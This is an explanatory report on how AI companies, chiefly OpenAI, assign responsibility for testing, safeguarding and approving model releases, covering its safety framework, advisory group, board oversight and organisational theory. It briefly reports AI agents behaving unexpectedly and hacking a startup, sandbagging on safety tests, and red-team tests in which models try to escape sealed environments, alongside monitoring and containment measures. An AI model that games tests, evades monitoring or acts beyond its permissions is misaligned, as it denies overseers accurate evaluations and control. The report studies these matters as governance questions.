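# Dedicated roles for responsible release at AI companies

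## How an AI model is released and who takes part

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google. Responsible release means testing such a model, limiting its risks, deciding whether and to whom to offer it, and monitoring and correcting it after launch. A company can give this work to people whose main job it is, or leave it to research and product teams alongside their other work. Do companies that leave it to those teams still release their models responsibly?

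In August 2026, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* that Chloé Bakalar had left the company. A person familiar with her role said she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and had not been replaced. A spokesperson responded that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI".

Whether such a departure affects what a company releases depends on who does what between training and launch.

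### From the first tests to withdrawal

OpenAI has published its release procedure in enough detail for an outsider to follow a model through it. The main document is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It is a frontier safety policy, meaning a developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and for what it must do in response to the results. Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release in the summer of 2026, is a useful example, though an awkward one because the company announced during those same weeks that it would rewrite the framework.

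At OpenAI, the preparedness team first tests what a model can do, according to the company's update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). Researchers measure how far the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. They run automated tests with a preset score that signals danger, using a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Where they need more evidence, specialists add laboratory studies or trials by outside evaluators. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

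This work produces a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. "High" means that the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could create a new kind of threat. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, reporting that, given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

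OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model if the finding is High, and while the model is still in development if the finding is Critical. Who does this work depends on the danger. To guard against customers who want to do harm, researchers train the model to refuse, engineers build systems that flag dangerous requests, and investigators block accounts. To guard against harmful actions the model might take on its own, security engineers restrict its internet access and credentials, and other staff set up AI monitors or human approval for its actions. The resulting Safeguards Report lists how severe harm could occur, the protection against each possibility, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk.

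The security part was slow for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model on 7 August until it met stricter controls (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*), and nearly two weeks later a significant number of workloads were still waiting. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

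Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff, before public release or without one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. This makes sense because a model can cause harm before anyone decides to release it. Employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post. Under the monitoring rules of August 2026, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research staff, who must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

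The system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its tests, the results for each category of severe risk, and its reasons for deploying, with details of the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise this information. The framework does not specify who writes the system card, but much of the material has to come from the people who wrote the two internal reports. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers have adopted such documents unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

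The next step is the go/no-go decision on whether to release, delay or cancel the model. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, receives this advice, makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions.

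Once a company decides to release a model, staff can open it to trusted customers first, verify identities, limit how much each customer may use it, and widen the group as they learn. Developers call this iterative deployment. Product and customer staff have a large part in it because the company must decide which customers to trust.

After launch, OpenAI's platform safety teams monitor how people use the model, act against rule-breakers, and report what they learn to the teams that handle earlier stages. Some faults are found only at this point or fixed only in the next version. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes one example. Outsiders can train a copycat model on the hidden reasoning that a frontier model produces before answering, and the copy may lack the original's protections. In the company's own automated tests, attempts to extract this reasoning succeeded 54.0%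 of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

Withdrawal is the least developed step on paper. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but not after it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The framework has no procedure for withdrawing a released model. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing, and the board may reverse a decision, presumably including a decision to release.

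### Kinds of safety work

News reports tend to put very different jobs under the word "safety", so a reader could easily think they all belong to one department. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* called Bakalar the latest in a string of departing safety leaders that included Johannes Heidecke, who ran the Safety Systems team, and Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment who had become chief futurist.

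The table separates the functions. Most of the distinctions come from OpenAI's update for the Paris summit, and the description of ethics comes from the Financial Times.

| Function | What the staff do | Where the work meets a release |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Develop methods that make models follow human intent reliably | During training; some of it concerns systems that do not exist yet |
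| Safety testing | Try to provoke harmful or unexpected behaviour in a particular model | Before launch, and again after large changes |
| Catastrophic-risk assessment | Forecast and measure capabilities that could cause mass harm | Before launch, as the basis for deciding which safeguards the model needs |
| Usage policy | Write the rules on what customers may do | Before launch, with revisions afterwards |
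| Abuse monitoring | Detect violations and block offenders | After launch |
| Security | Protect models from theft and contain them during tests | From training onwards |
| Ethics | Advise on model development, on how people interact with AI and on questions such as machine consciousness | No fixed point in the *Preparedness Framework* |

Safety testing and catastrophic-risk assessment are the easiest to confuse, since both involve experts attacking a model. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes safety testers who look for harmful or unwanted behaviour in a wide range of fields. Catastrophic-risk assessment under the framework covers only much more severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

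That bar explains the last row. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour and its usage policies, and it also studies the effects of its products on emotional well-being separately. In IE Insights' *Who Decides AI's Values?*, Bakalar said she would ask people building a new technology what challenges would follow if it became far bigger than they expected, and what it would do to people in the long run. A model can pass the whole severe-risk review without anyone having asked these questions, and a company can keep every step of that review after losing its ethicist.

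Team names are a poor guide to who does what in a release. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes the framework's first version as making the Safety Systems team responsible for reducing risks after deployment, while the 2025 update assigned monitoring and enforcement to platform safety.

The same distinctions matter when a company closes a research team. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems much more capable than people, and distributed the work elsewhere. OpenAI had already set up its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, together with a dedicated preparedness team, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The closure removed a research programme but not the formal review of releases, which the April 2025 framework still assigned to the Safety Advisory Group.

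Closing the research team may still have done damage, but the effects would be less visible and take longer to appear than those of closing the team that runs the tests, which would show at the next launch. Reviewers depend on tests and safeguards that researchers have to invent. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use, among the problems that need more research. If nobody works on that, reviewers will still receive reports, but the reports will be less reliable.

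### What a company can give or withhold

Even when a company has someone doing safety work, how much that work can affect a release depends on four things. The company can grant any of them without the others.

Examining a model before its launch date takes enough qualified people, with enough hours and computing power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the chief executive, or a designee, to provide these resources. Headcount alone can be misleading, because a team of constant size that has twice as many models to examine has half the time for each. OpenAI gave its faster pace of releases as a reason for relying more on automated tests. Monitoring also takes resources, and Help Net Security reported that it adds an estimated 20% to the computing that OpenAI monitors.

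A named owner is an identifiable person or team who is accountable if the work does not get done, even if others do some of it. OpenAI has named owners for severe risks. The chief executive is accountable for the release decision, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group for the group's conclusions. By the spokesperson's account, the company has no named owner for ethics.

A reviewer's reporting line is the chain of managers the reviewer answers to. It is independent when the people who appoint, promote and dismiss the reviewer are not the people who want the product released. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and also receives their advice, so the group is not independent in this sense. Glaese's title combines research and safety, which raises a similar question about independence at a lower level of the company.

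Authority to stop a release is the power to delay or cancel it, not just advise against it. It differs from the power to halt an experiment. The employees who must pause a suspicious training run within half an hour have authority over that run, but that does not mean any of them could delay or cancel a launch.

A job title does not show how much staff or authority comes with a role. A company might employ hundreds of testers but be free to ignore their advice. Another might give one officer a veto but no staff, so the officer would rarely know when to use it.

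### What counts as responsible

In this report, a developer releases a model responsibly if it tests the model adequately beforehand, if the findings can change the decision to release, if it reports them publicly, and if it corrects the faults that appear later. The definition is procedural because a careless company can be lucky and a careful one can miss something, so the outcome of a single launch proves little.

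"Adequately" is the hardest of these to define. Ziosi and colleagues note that the field has no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier models, so there is no agreed list of sufficient tests. At a minimum, the tests should cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and testers should try as hard as a real attacker would.

Test results can affect a release decision only if some results would lead to a different decision. Established risk management addresses this by setting the criteria for acceptable risk in advance and then comparing the results with them. If a company sees the scores before deciding what risk it can accept, the test doesn't constrain its decision.

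Public reporting has to let outsiders compare a model's test results with the company's decision to release it. A model card that gives scores but doesn't explain why the company released the model provides only half of what they need, and heavy redaction can hide the results as well.

A company can correct faults, including those its employees find, only if they reach someone who can act on them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and began introducing a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By then the company had been publishing rules on catastrophic risk for almost three years.

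## Arguments for a dedicated owner and for shared responsibility

The debate over dedicated roles is mostly about how to get news of a fault from the person who finds it to the person who can act on it. Supporters of shared responsibility want the staff who build a model to look for its faults and fix them as they go. Supporters of a dedicated owner expect those staff to be too busy, or too keen on the launch, to do this reliably. A third group doubts that companies will keep to either arrangement when a competitor is about to release something better.

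### The case for sharing the work

OpenAI denied that ethics had a single owner, and its spokesperson told the Financial Times that ethical considerations were "deeply embedded into the model-building process", with several research teams driving them. A sensible argument for this approach is that researchers settle much of a model's behaviour during training, when they choose which answers to reward. An ethicist who sees only the finished product can object to it but can't easily change it. However, OpenAI did not say which teams it meant or what they do, so outsiders can't check the claim.

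Bakalar held a similar view while she had the job. "Ethics is actually everyone's responsibility," she told a conference audience, adding that an AI developer should never have just one person as its "moral centre". She argued partly from legitimacy, telling IE Insights that no single person with a multi-billion-dollar company should dictate what is right for everybody, and that outside experts, regulators, users and the people building the technology should all have a say. She also wanted staff to be able to put ethics into practice, because a list of principles changes little by itself. At Meta she spent six years leading ethics programmes and working their principles into Instagram and Facebook, which is hard to do without the product teams.

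Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a more operational reason in July 2026, when the company placed its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. In a memo quoted in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), he told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", which had shortened release cycles and created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also said in a statement to WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

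A safety team that waits for a finished model has to fit testing, any repairs and retesting into the time left before launch, and shorter release cycles leave less of that time. If the same people take part in training, they can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* sets this benefit against the critics' reply that a safety team reporting inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Chen's reasons are about speed and coordination, and they don't address that reply.

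TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) is mostly critical of OpenAI, but it also gives another argument against a central team. Such a team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and then forget them, because the people writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team the article discusses.

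Elon Musk argued for shared responsibility in February 2026, after press reports that his AI company xAI had no safety team left. He wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissed a dedicated safety team as "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He said Tesla and SpaceX had excellent safety records and no safety team. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that both companies do have such staff. Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. The Tesla example is a little weak, since that team may deal more with factories than with cars, but the SpaceX teams are directly relevant. The blogger also pointed out that security, recruiting and cost control are everyone's job too, but still need dedicated teams.

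Musk's remark about powerless departments is harder to dismiss, because a company can use such a department to reassure the public without changing any release. This risk is as good a reason to give the department power as to abolish it.

Of these people, only Musk argued against having dedicated safety staff at all. Bakalar wanted more people involved in work that she still led. Chen changed the safety teams' reporting line and kept an interim head of safety systems.

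### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The same problem can easily arise when a company releases an AI model. A researcher might choose the tests, an engineer build a filter, a product manager set the date, and an executive approve the launch after reading a summary. If something goes wrong, each can truthfully say that they did only a small part or did not know about the rest.

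Thompson judges responsibility by a causal criterion, whether a person's act or failure to act contributed to the outcome, and a volitional criterion, whether they acted knowingly and freely. People deny the first with excuses such as "it would have happened without me" and the second with excuses such as "nobody told me". A dedicated role weakens both kinds of excuse. If a company makes one person answerable for checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a missing check is clearly that person's omission, and they would struggle to plead ignorance of something it was their job to find out. Because they know this in advance, they have a reason to do the check.

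Advocates of a dedicated owner must themselves argue that the prospect of blame afterwards leads people to take care beforehand. Thompson's remedy was to hold each contributor personally responsible. He thought it a distortion to blame the person at the top of the hierarchy or the group as a whole, so appointing a head of safety to take the blame for everyone else would not meet his objection.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees replied in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that Thompson and others had been too quick to find gaps in individual responsibility when several people act together. They may be right, but outsiders assigning responsibility still need to know who knew what and who did what. A company that shares safety work informally may have no record of either.

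### Rewards for work that a company can measure

Staff may neglect safety work even if nobody tells them to. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain how this can happen, using examples from outside AI. One is the dispute over paying schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and sacrifice curiosity and creative thinking.

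Their model is easiest to follow in a simplified version with two tasks. An employee gives an amount of attention *t₁* to shipping a product and *t₂* to checking it for faults. The employer has only an imperfect measure of each, and pays a fixed wage *b* plus a bonus at the rate *a₁* on the first measure and *a₂* on the second. The job is then worth this much to the employee:

*b + a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(a₁²v₁ + a₂²v₂)*

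*C* represents the burden of all that attention on the employee. The terms *v₁* and *v₂* represent how much luck affects each measure, and *r* represents how much the employee dislikes uncertain pay.

An extra hour of work is equally tiring on either task, because *C* depends only on total hours worked. If the bonus rate for shipping is higher, the employee earns more by spending each hour on shipping, so in this simplified model they do no checking. An employer who wants both tasks done therefore has to make the two rates equal.

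Checking is hard to measure. A month without incidents after a launch may mean that the checks were good, or only that nobody attacked the model, so *v₂* is large. A high bonus for checking would make part of the employee's pay depend on luck, so the employer would have to pay more to make the job worth taking.

One solution is to reduce the bonus for shipping. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a flat wage can be the best contract even when the employer has good measures of output. Another is to divide the tasks between people. In their model with two equally able employees, no task should have two owners, since the employer would then have to compensate both for the same risk. One employee should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other should get the hardest to measure, with weaker bonuses and a lighter workload.

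For a frontier developer, this would mean separating testers from launch managers and not tying the testers' pay to launches. Company shares complicate this, because employees who own them gain from a successful launch whatever their job.

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work, because an employer can't always separate quality from output. A company can give a finished AI model to separate testers, but training it to refuse dangerous requests is part of making it. Their argument therefore supports independent testing better than it supports a separate team for building safeguards. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also leaves out cases where doing one task makes another easier, which is roughly what Chen expects when safety staff work alongside researchers. Their model has no bearing on who should make the go/no-go decision. A company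 that prefers shared responsibility could instead stop rewarding product staff for meeting launch dates.

### Three lines of defence

Some companies in other industries combine shared work with dedicated owners. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposes that AI companies copy an arrangement common in finance. The first line is the managers who run research and products and manage the risks of what they make. Responsibility runs from project leads up to the executive in charge of research or product development. The second line is specialists in risk, law and compliance, who help the first line and challenge its methods, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process. The third line is internal audit, whose staff work independently of management, check the other two lines, and report to the board. Without internal audit, the board's part-time members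 would depend on executives for information about those executives' own performance.

Schuett thinks this could close gaps in coverage. He says these gaps can arise when nobody is responsible for managing a certain risk, when two teams each assume that the other is managing it, or when the person responsible lacks the expertise, information or time. For example, security staff might believe the testing team checks whether a model can escape its test environment, while the testing team believes that security does. If the company has to write down a first-line owner, it will probably notice the confusion. The second line can then supply missing expertise. If both lines miss the problem, an auditor who asks for the test results will discover that there aren't any.

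Schuett writes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, and that companies should arguably avoid giving them second-line duties. A company could therefore employ many dedicated safety researchers and still lack the kind of owner he has in mind. At a large technology company, he would rather extend the existing risk team than create a new one for AI, since a new team could make it unclear who is responsible.

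Schuett also reports serious criticisms. Second-line staff may work so closely with the people seeking profit that they adopt the same attitude to risk. They may lack the skill to challenge the first line, or not realise that the first line chooses what they see. He quotes a remark by Davies and Zhivitskaya that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". This is the problem of many hands again, within the structure meant to solve it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of respondents said that their organisations used the arrangement, yet Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk.

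### The case for outside constraint

These arguments assume that a company will keep its arrangement when doing so becomes expensive. In NPR's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that all the leading developers claim to want to build AI the right way, but questioned whether the public can trust them with "a competitor breathing down their neck". In a January 2026 interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and other companies skipped internal safety procedures to release something similar quickly. She also said that she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter while she was on OpenAI's board, which means she had no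 chance to oversee the decision to release it.

If a head of safety vetoes a release, the company may lose customers to a rival every week of the delay, while much of the harm prevented would have fallen on people outside the company. The executives who granted the veto can withdraw it or appoint a successor who is less likely to use it. A head of safety who expects this may save the veto for extreme cases. The company would lose far fewer customers by waiting if every rival had to accept the same delay.

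Some chief executives now say much the same. Bond (2026) reports in *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told CNN that "the industry has to work together" and that, to some extent, the world does too. He proposed that developers bring in independent evaluators and said that Anthropic was already doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Both have an interest in this, since an industry-wide slowdown also protects the leading companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who has no model to sell, made a related point in Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*. She said that there was "no silver bullet", but that changing developers' incentives could give them more time for safety testing.

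Schuett notes that external auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to share sensitive information with them, and that audits typically cover a single point in time. Outside evaluators also need someone inside the company who has to respond to their findings.

Companies do sometimes hold back. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying its latest model over safety concerns, and Toner called this a good decision. But the announcement followed widespread reports of the company's AI agents behaving unexpectedly, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI would do without public scrutiny.

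### An invented example

One way to compare these arguments is to consider how likely each arrangement is to stop the release of a model with a serious fault. The fault stops the release only if someone finds it, the finder reports it to the decision-maker, and the decision-maker acts on the report. The overall chance is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps happened.

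| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Found | Reported | Acted on | Release stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Separate team that only advises | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Shared work whose reports bind the decision-maker | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Separate team with authority to stop the release | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.49 |

Sharing responsibility makes a fault more likely to be found, because more people handle the model and know it well. However, busy engineers who find a fault are less likely to report it, because they may assume that someone else has already done so or may not want to hold up colleagues.

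When reports carry equal weight, the separate team does better, with a 0.54 chance of both finding and reporting the fault, against 0.40 for shared work. Shared work would do better if its chance of reporting rose from 0.5 to above 0.675, or if the separate team's chance of finding the fault fell from 0.6 to below about 0.44. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even if the sharing teams found every fault, they would report only half, and 0.50 is still below 0.54. With these numbers, a company that shares safety work gains more from making it easy and safe to report faults than from having more people look for them.

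Power over the release decision can matter more than having a separate team. Shared responsibility with binding reports does better than a separate advisory team if the decision-maker acts on half of that team's reports. The two would do equally well if the decision-maker acted on two thirds.

Toner's worry affects the "acted on" column. If competition cuts the chance of action to 0.2 under every arrangement, moving staff around achieves very little. The separate team would have a 0.11 chance of stopping the release, with or without formal authority, compared with 0.08 under shared work.

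A company can also have both. If product staff and a separate team search independently, the chance that at least one of them reports the fault is 1 − (0.60 × 0.46), or about 0.72. If reports are binding, the chance of stopping the release is then 0.65, the highest figure in the example, which is a reason to have both. However, assuming full independence is optimistic, because both groups may rely on the same tests and miss the same faults.

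The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A team with authority will sometimes stop a model that is safe and useful, and Bakalar told IE Insights that she saw the biggest risk as opportunity cost, meaning the benefits people would miss. The three chances also affect one another. Engineers who fear a veto may tell the safety team less, so it finds fewer faults, but staff who see that reports have an effect may submit more of them.

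### What each view predicts

If shared responsibility works as Chen and OpenAI describe, staff should find faults earlier, and a company should be able to merge or close a safety team without testing less thoroughly or later. Research and product staff should sometimes ask for a delay themselves. Last-minute cancellations should be rare, but a company that ignores faults will also rarely cancel a launch, which makes this view hard to test. System cards may help distinguish the two kinds of company, since one that fixes faults early should be able to describe some that its staff found and corrected during training. Repeated cases in which several teams knew of a fault and none reported it would be strong evidence against shared responsibility.

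If dedicated owners matter, risks should be neglected most where no one owns them. Those risks would go untested, some kinds of test would lapse after the people who ran them left, and after a failure, investigators would struggle to establish who decided what. Where a dedicated team could only advise, companies would sometimes release models despite its accurate warnings. The view would be hard to defend if companies with strong, independent safety teams released their models no more carefully than companies without them.

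If outside constraints matter most, a company's internal structure should have little effect on its releases. Developers with quite different structures should all cut testing short when a rival launches something and loosen their own rules when they fall behind. They should show restraint mostly in response to new laws, public incidents or agreements between companies. The clearest evidence against this view would be a company that gave up a valuable launch because an internal officer objected, even though its rivals pressed ahead and nobody outside the company knew of the problem.

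## What company policies say about who can stop a release

A company that wants someone to be able to veto a release would naturally name that person in its frontier safety policy. Twelve AI companies had published such a policy when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them. The policies overlap a good deal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists shared elements that include conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight.

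A promise to halt a release does little unless someone is responsible for noticing when the conditions for halting are met, and the people who want the product released can't simply overrule that person. OpenAI's policy is a useful example because it specifies who advises, who decides and which body can reverse the decision.

### How OpenAI divides the decision

OpenAI set out these roles in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), most of the text dated from December 2023, and OpenAI decided on the August 2026 rewrite because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The table shows how OpenAI divided the work in the 2025 version.

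| Who | Part in a release | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the tests | Measure what the model can do | Not stated |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the risk and the safeguards, then makes a recommendation | None; leadership can reject its advice or decide without it |
| Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk | Full, unless the board intervenes |
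| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Reviews decisions and can demand reports | Not stated separately from the board's |
| Board of directors | Oversees leadership | Can reverse a decision or require a different course |

OpenAI specified, "for the avoidance of doubt", that leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster". There is a reasonable case for this, since a committee that could block a launch by failing to meet would have a veto it never had to explain. The drawback is that the chief executive can also go ahead before the group has finished its work.

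Before OpenAI deploys a model rated High, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". If the group concluded that a model's protections against cyberattacks were too weak, the chief executive could disagree about what is sufficient and launch the model without admitting to a breach of the commitment. The group would have only its own judgement to support its objection.

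An override would leave a record inside the company. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, along with its decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the policy. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for a deployment, but it does not explicitly promise to tell the public if its advisers opposed it.

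The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one person can settle what a divided group recommends. Leadership appoints the chair and expects the role to rotate. Rotation stops one chair's blind spots from becoming permanent, but it also lets leadership replace an inconvenient chair without dismissing anyone. Members' one-year terms let leadership replace them in the same way. OpenAI can reappoint members to keep their experience, which gives those who want to stay a reason to avoid fights.

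OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for most launches, since a narrow fix is better than a long delay if both work equally well, but it may make the group slower to recommend cancelling a launch.

### Decisions before the final one

The Safety Advisory Group has more influence earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it can ask for deeper tests. When staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model, the group decides. It also determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a model that hasn't crossed one may need no new safeguards. Wrongly deciding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold could matter more than a mistake in the final recommendation, because nobody would prepare the protections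 that the chief executive is supposed to consider.

The group can rule only on cases that reach it. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, significant changes to how customers can use an existing model, and updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Someone has to notice that an update is unexpectedly capable before the group can examine it, but OpenAI did not assign that job to anyone in its list of decision-making roles.

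The 2025 list has no entry for a testing team either. It gives duties to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board committee, and mentions the leader of the safety organisation as the group's partner. In the first version, according to the text in AGORA, OpenAI made the preparedness team responsible for the technical work, for regular reports to the group, and for collecting recommendations from other teams.

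OpenAI still described a preparedness team in its update for the Paris summit that year. But a company that leaves its testers out of its decision-making rules can merge or split their team without changing those rules. Supporters of shared responsibility could reasonably see this as useful flexibility, while supporters of a dedicated owner see it as a weakness because staff who think testing has suffered after a reorganisation couldn't show that the company had broken a rule.

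### Halts and exceptions

OpenAI's strictest rule applies to models at the Critical level. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule applies regardless of launch date, even to a model that OpenAI never intends to sell.

However, OpenAI writes the standard for ending the halt. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after determining that Astra might already have reached that level. Rules are harder to write impartially for a model that already exists, because everyone involved knows which product a strict standard would delay.

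OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability under weaker safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this.

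These conditions prevent OpenAI from matching or undercutting a careless rival, but still let it move most of the way towards that rival's standard. If every developer had the same exception, all of their standards could end up only slightly above that of the least careful one. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this. Once one dangerous model is available, a second adds less danger than the first, so it is easier to argue that the increase is not meaningful. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

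This is a written version of Helen Toner's worry about competition. The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of the conditions, because customers, governments and other developers would learn that OpenAI had lowered its requirements and for which kind of danger.

Amendments follow the same path as releases. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The executive the rules are meant to restrain can therefore change them, subject to the board. OpenAI published a list of changes with the 2025 version, which shows some of the loosening. For example, the company gave less priority to safety drills and said it was turning to continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a list of changes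 or the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has made a sensible correction or backed away from a commitment.

### What the board committee can do

OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee a board oversight committee in 2024. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were retired general Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

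OpenAI said at the time that leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, "along with the full board", would have authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The source is a copy of a report by The Verge, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, hosted at thevergetoday.pages.dev.

The 2025 framework is less clear about the committee's own power. It gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions and require reports, while the board may reverse a decision where necessary. This is compatible with the 2024 statement if the committee finds a problem and the full board acts on it. The two documents would give different results if the committee wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not. The 2024 statement suggests that the committee has its own authority, but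 "along with the full board" could also mean that the committee and the board have to act together.

Under the framework, the committee can reverse a release decision, but its approval isn't required, so a launch goes ahead unless directors intervene. To do that, they need to hear about the problem in time and understand it well enough to overrule the chief executive. Much of what they know comes from briefings by the managers whose decision they are reviewing, a weakness that Schuett wanted internal auditors to correct. The committee's right to demand reports helps if its members know what to ask for.

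The Verge also questioned the committee's independence because its members sit on the company's wider board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already left the committee, which removed the most obvious conflict, since he would otherwise have been overseeing his own decisions. The overlap isn't a fault in itself, because directors have to be on the board to use its powers. It would matter more if the members had a financial interest in launches or relied on management for all their information.

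The committee has reviewed at least one launch, that of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It examined the criteria OpenAI used to decide whether the model was fit for release, along with the results of the safety tests. This is evidence that the committee had access to the right material, but because o1 was released, the review doesn't show whether the directors would have delayed it if the results had been worse. A delay by OpenAI would be evidence of the committee's power only if the directors, rather than management, insisted on it.

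### A review before each stage

Under the procedure OpenAI described in November 2026, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. The staff responsible must judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it will have access to.

During research, when OpenAI is less certain that a model will behave as intended, it relies mainly on monitoring and a sealed computing environment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact models they are supposed to be isolated from. Once employees use a model for practical work, the model needs wider access, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

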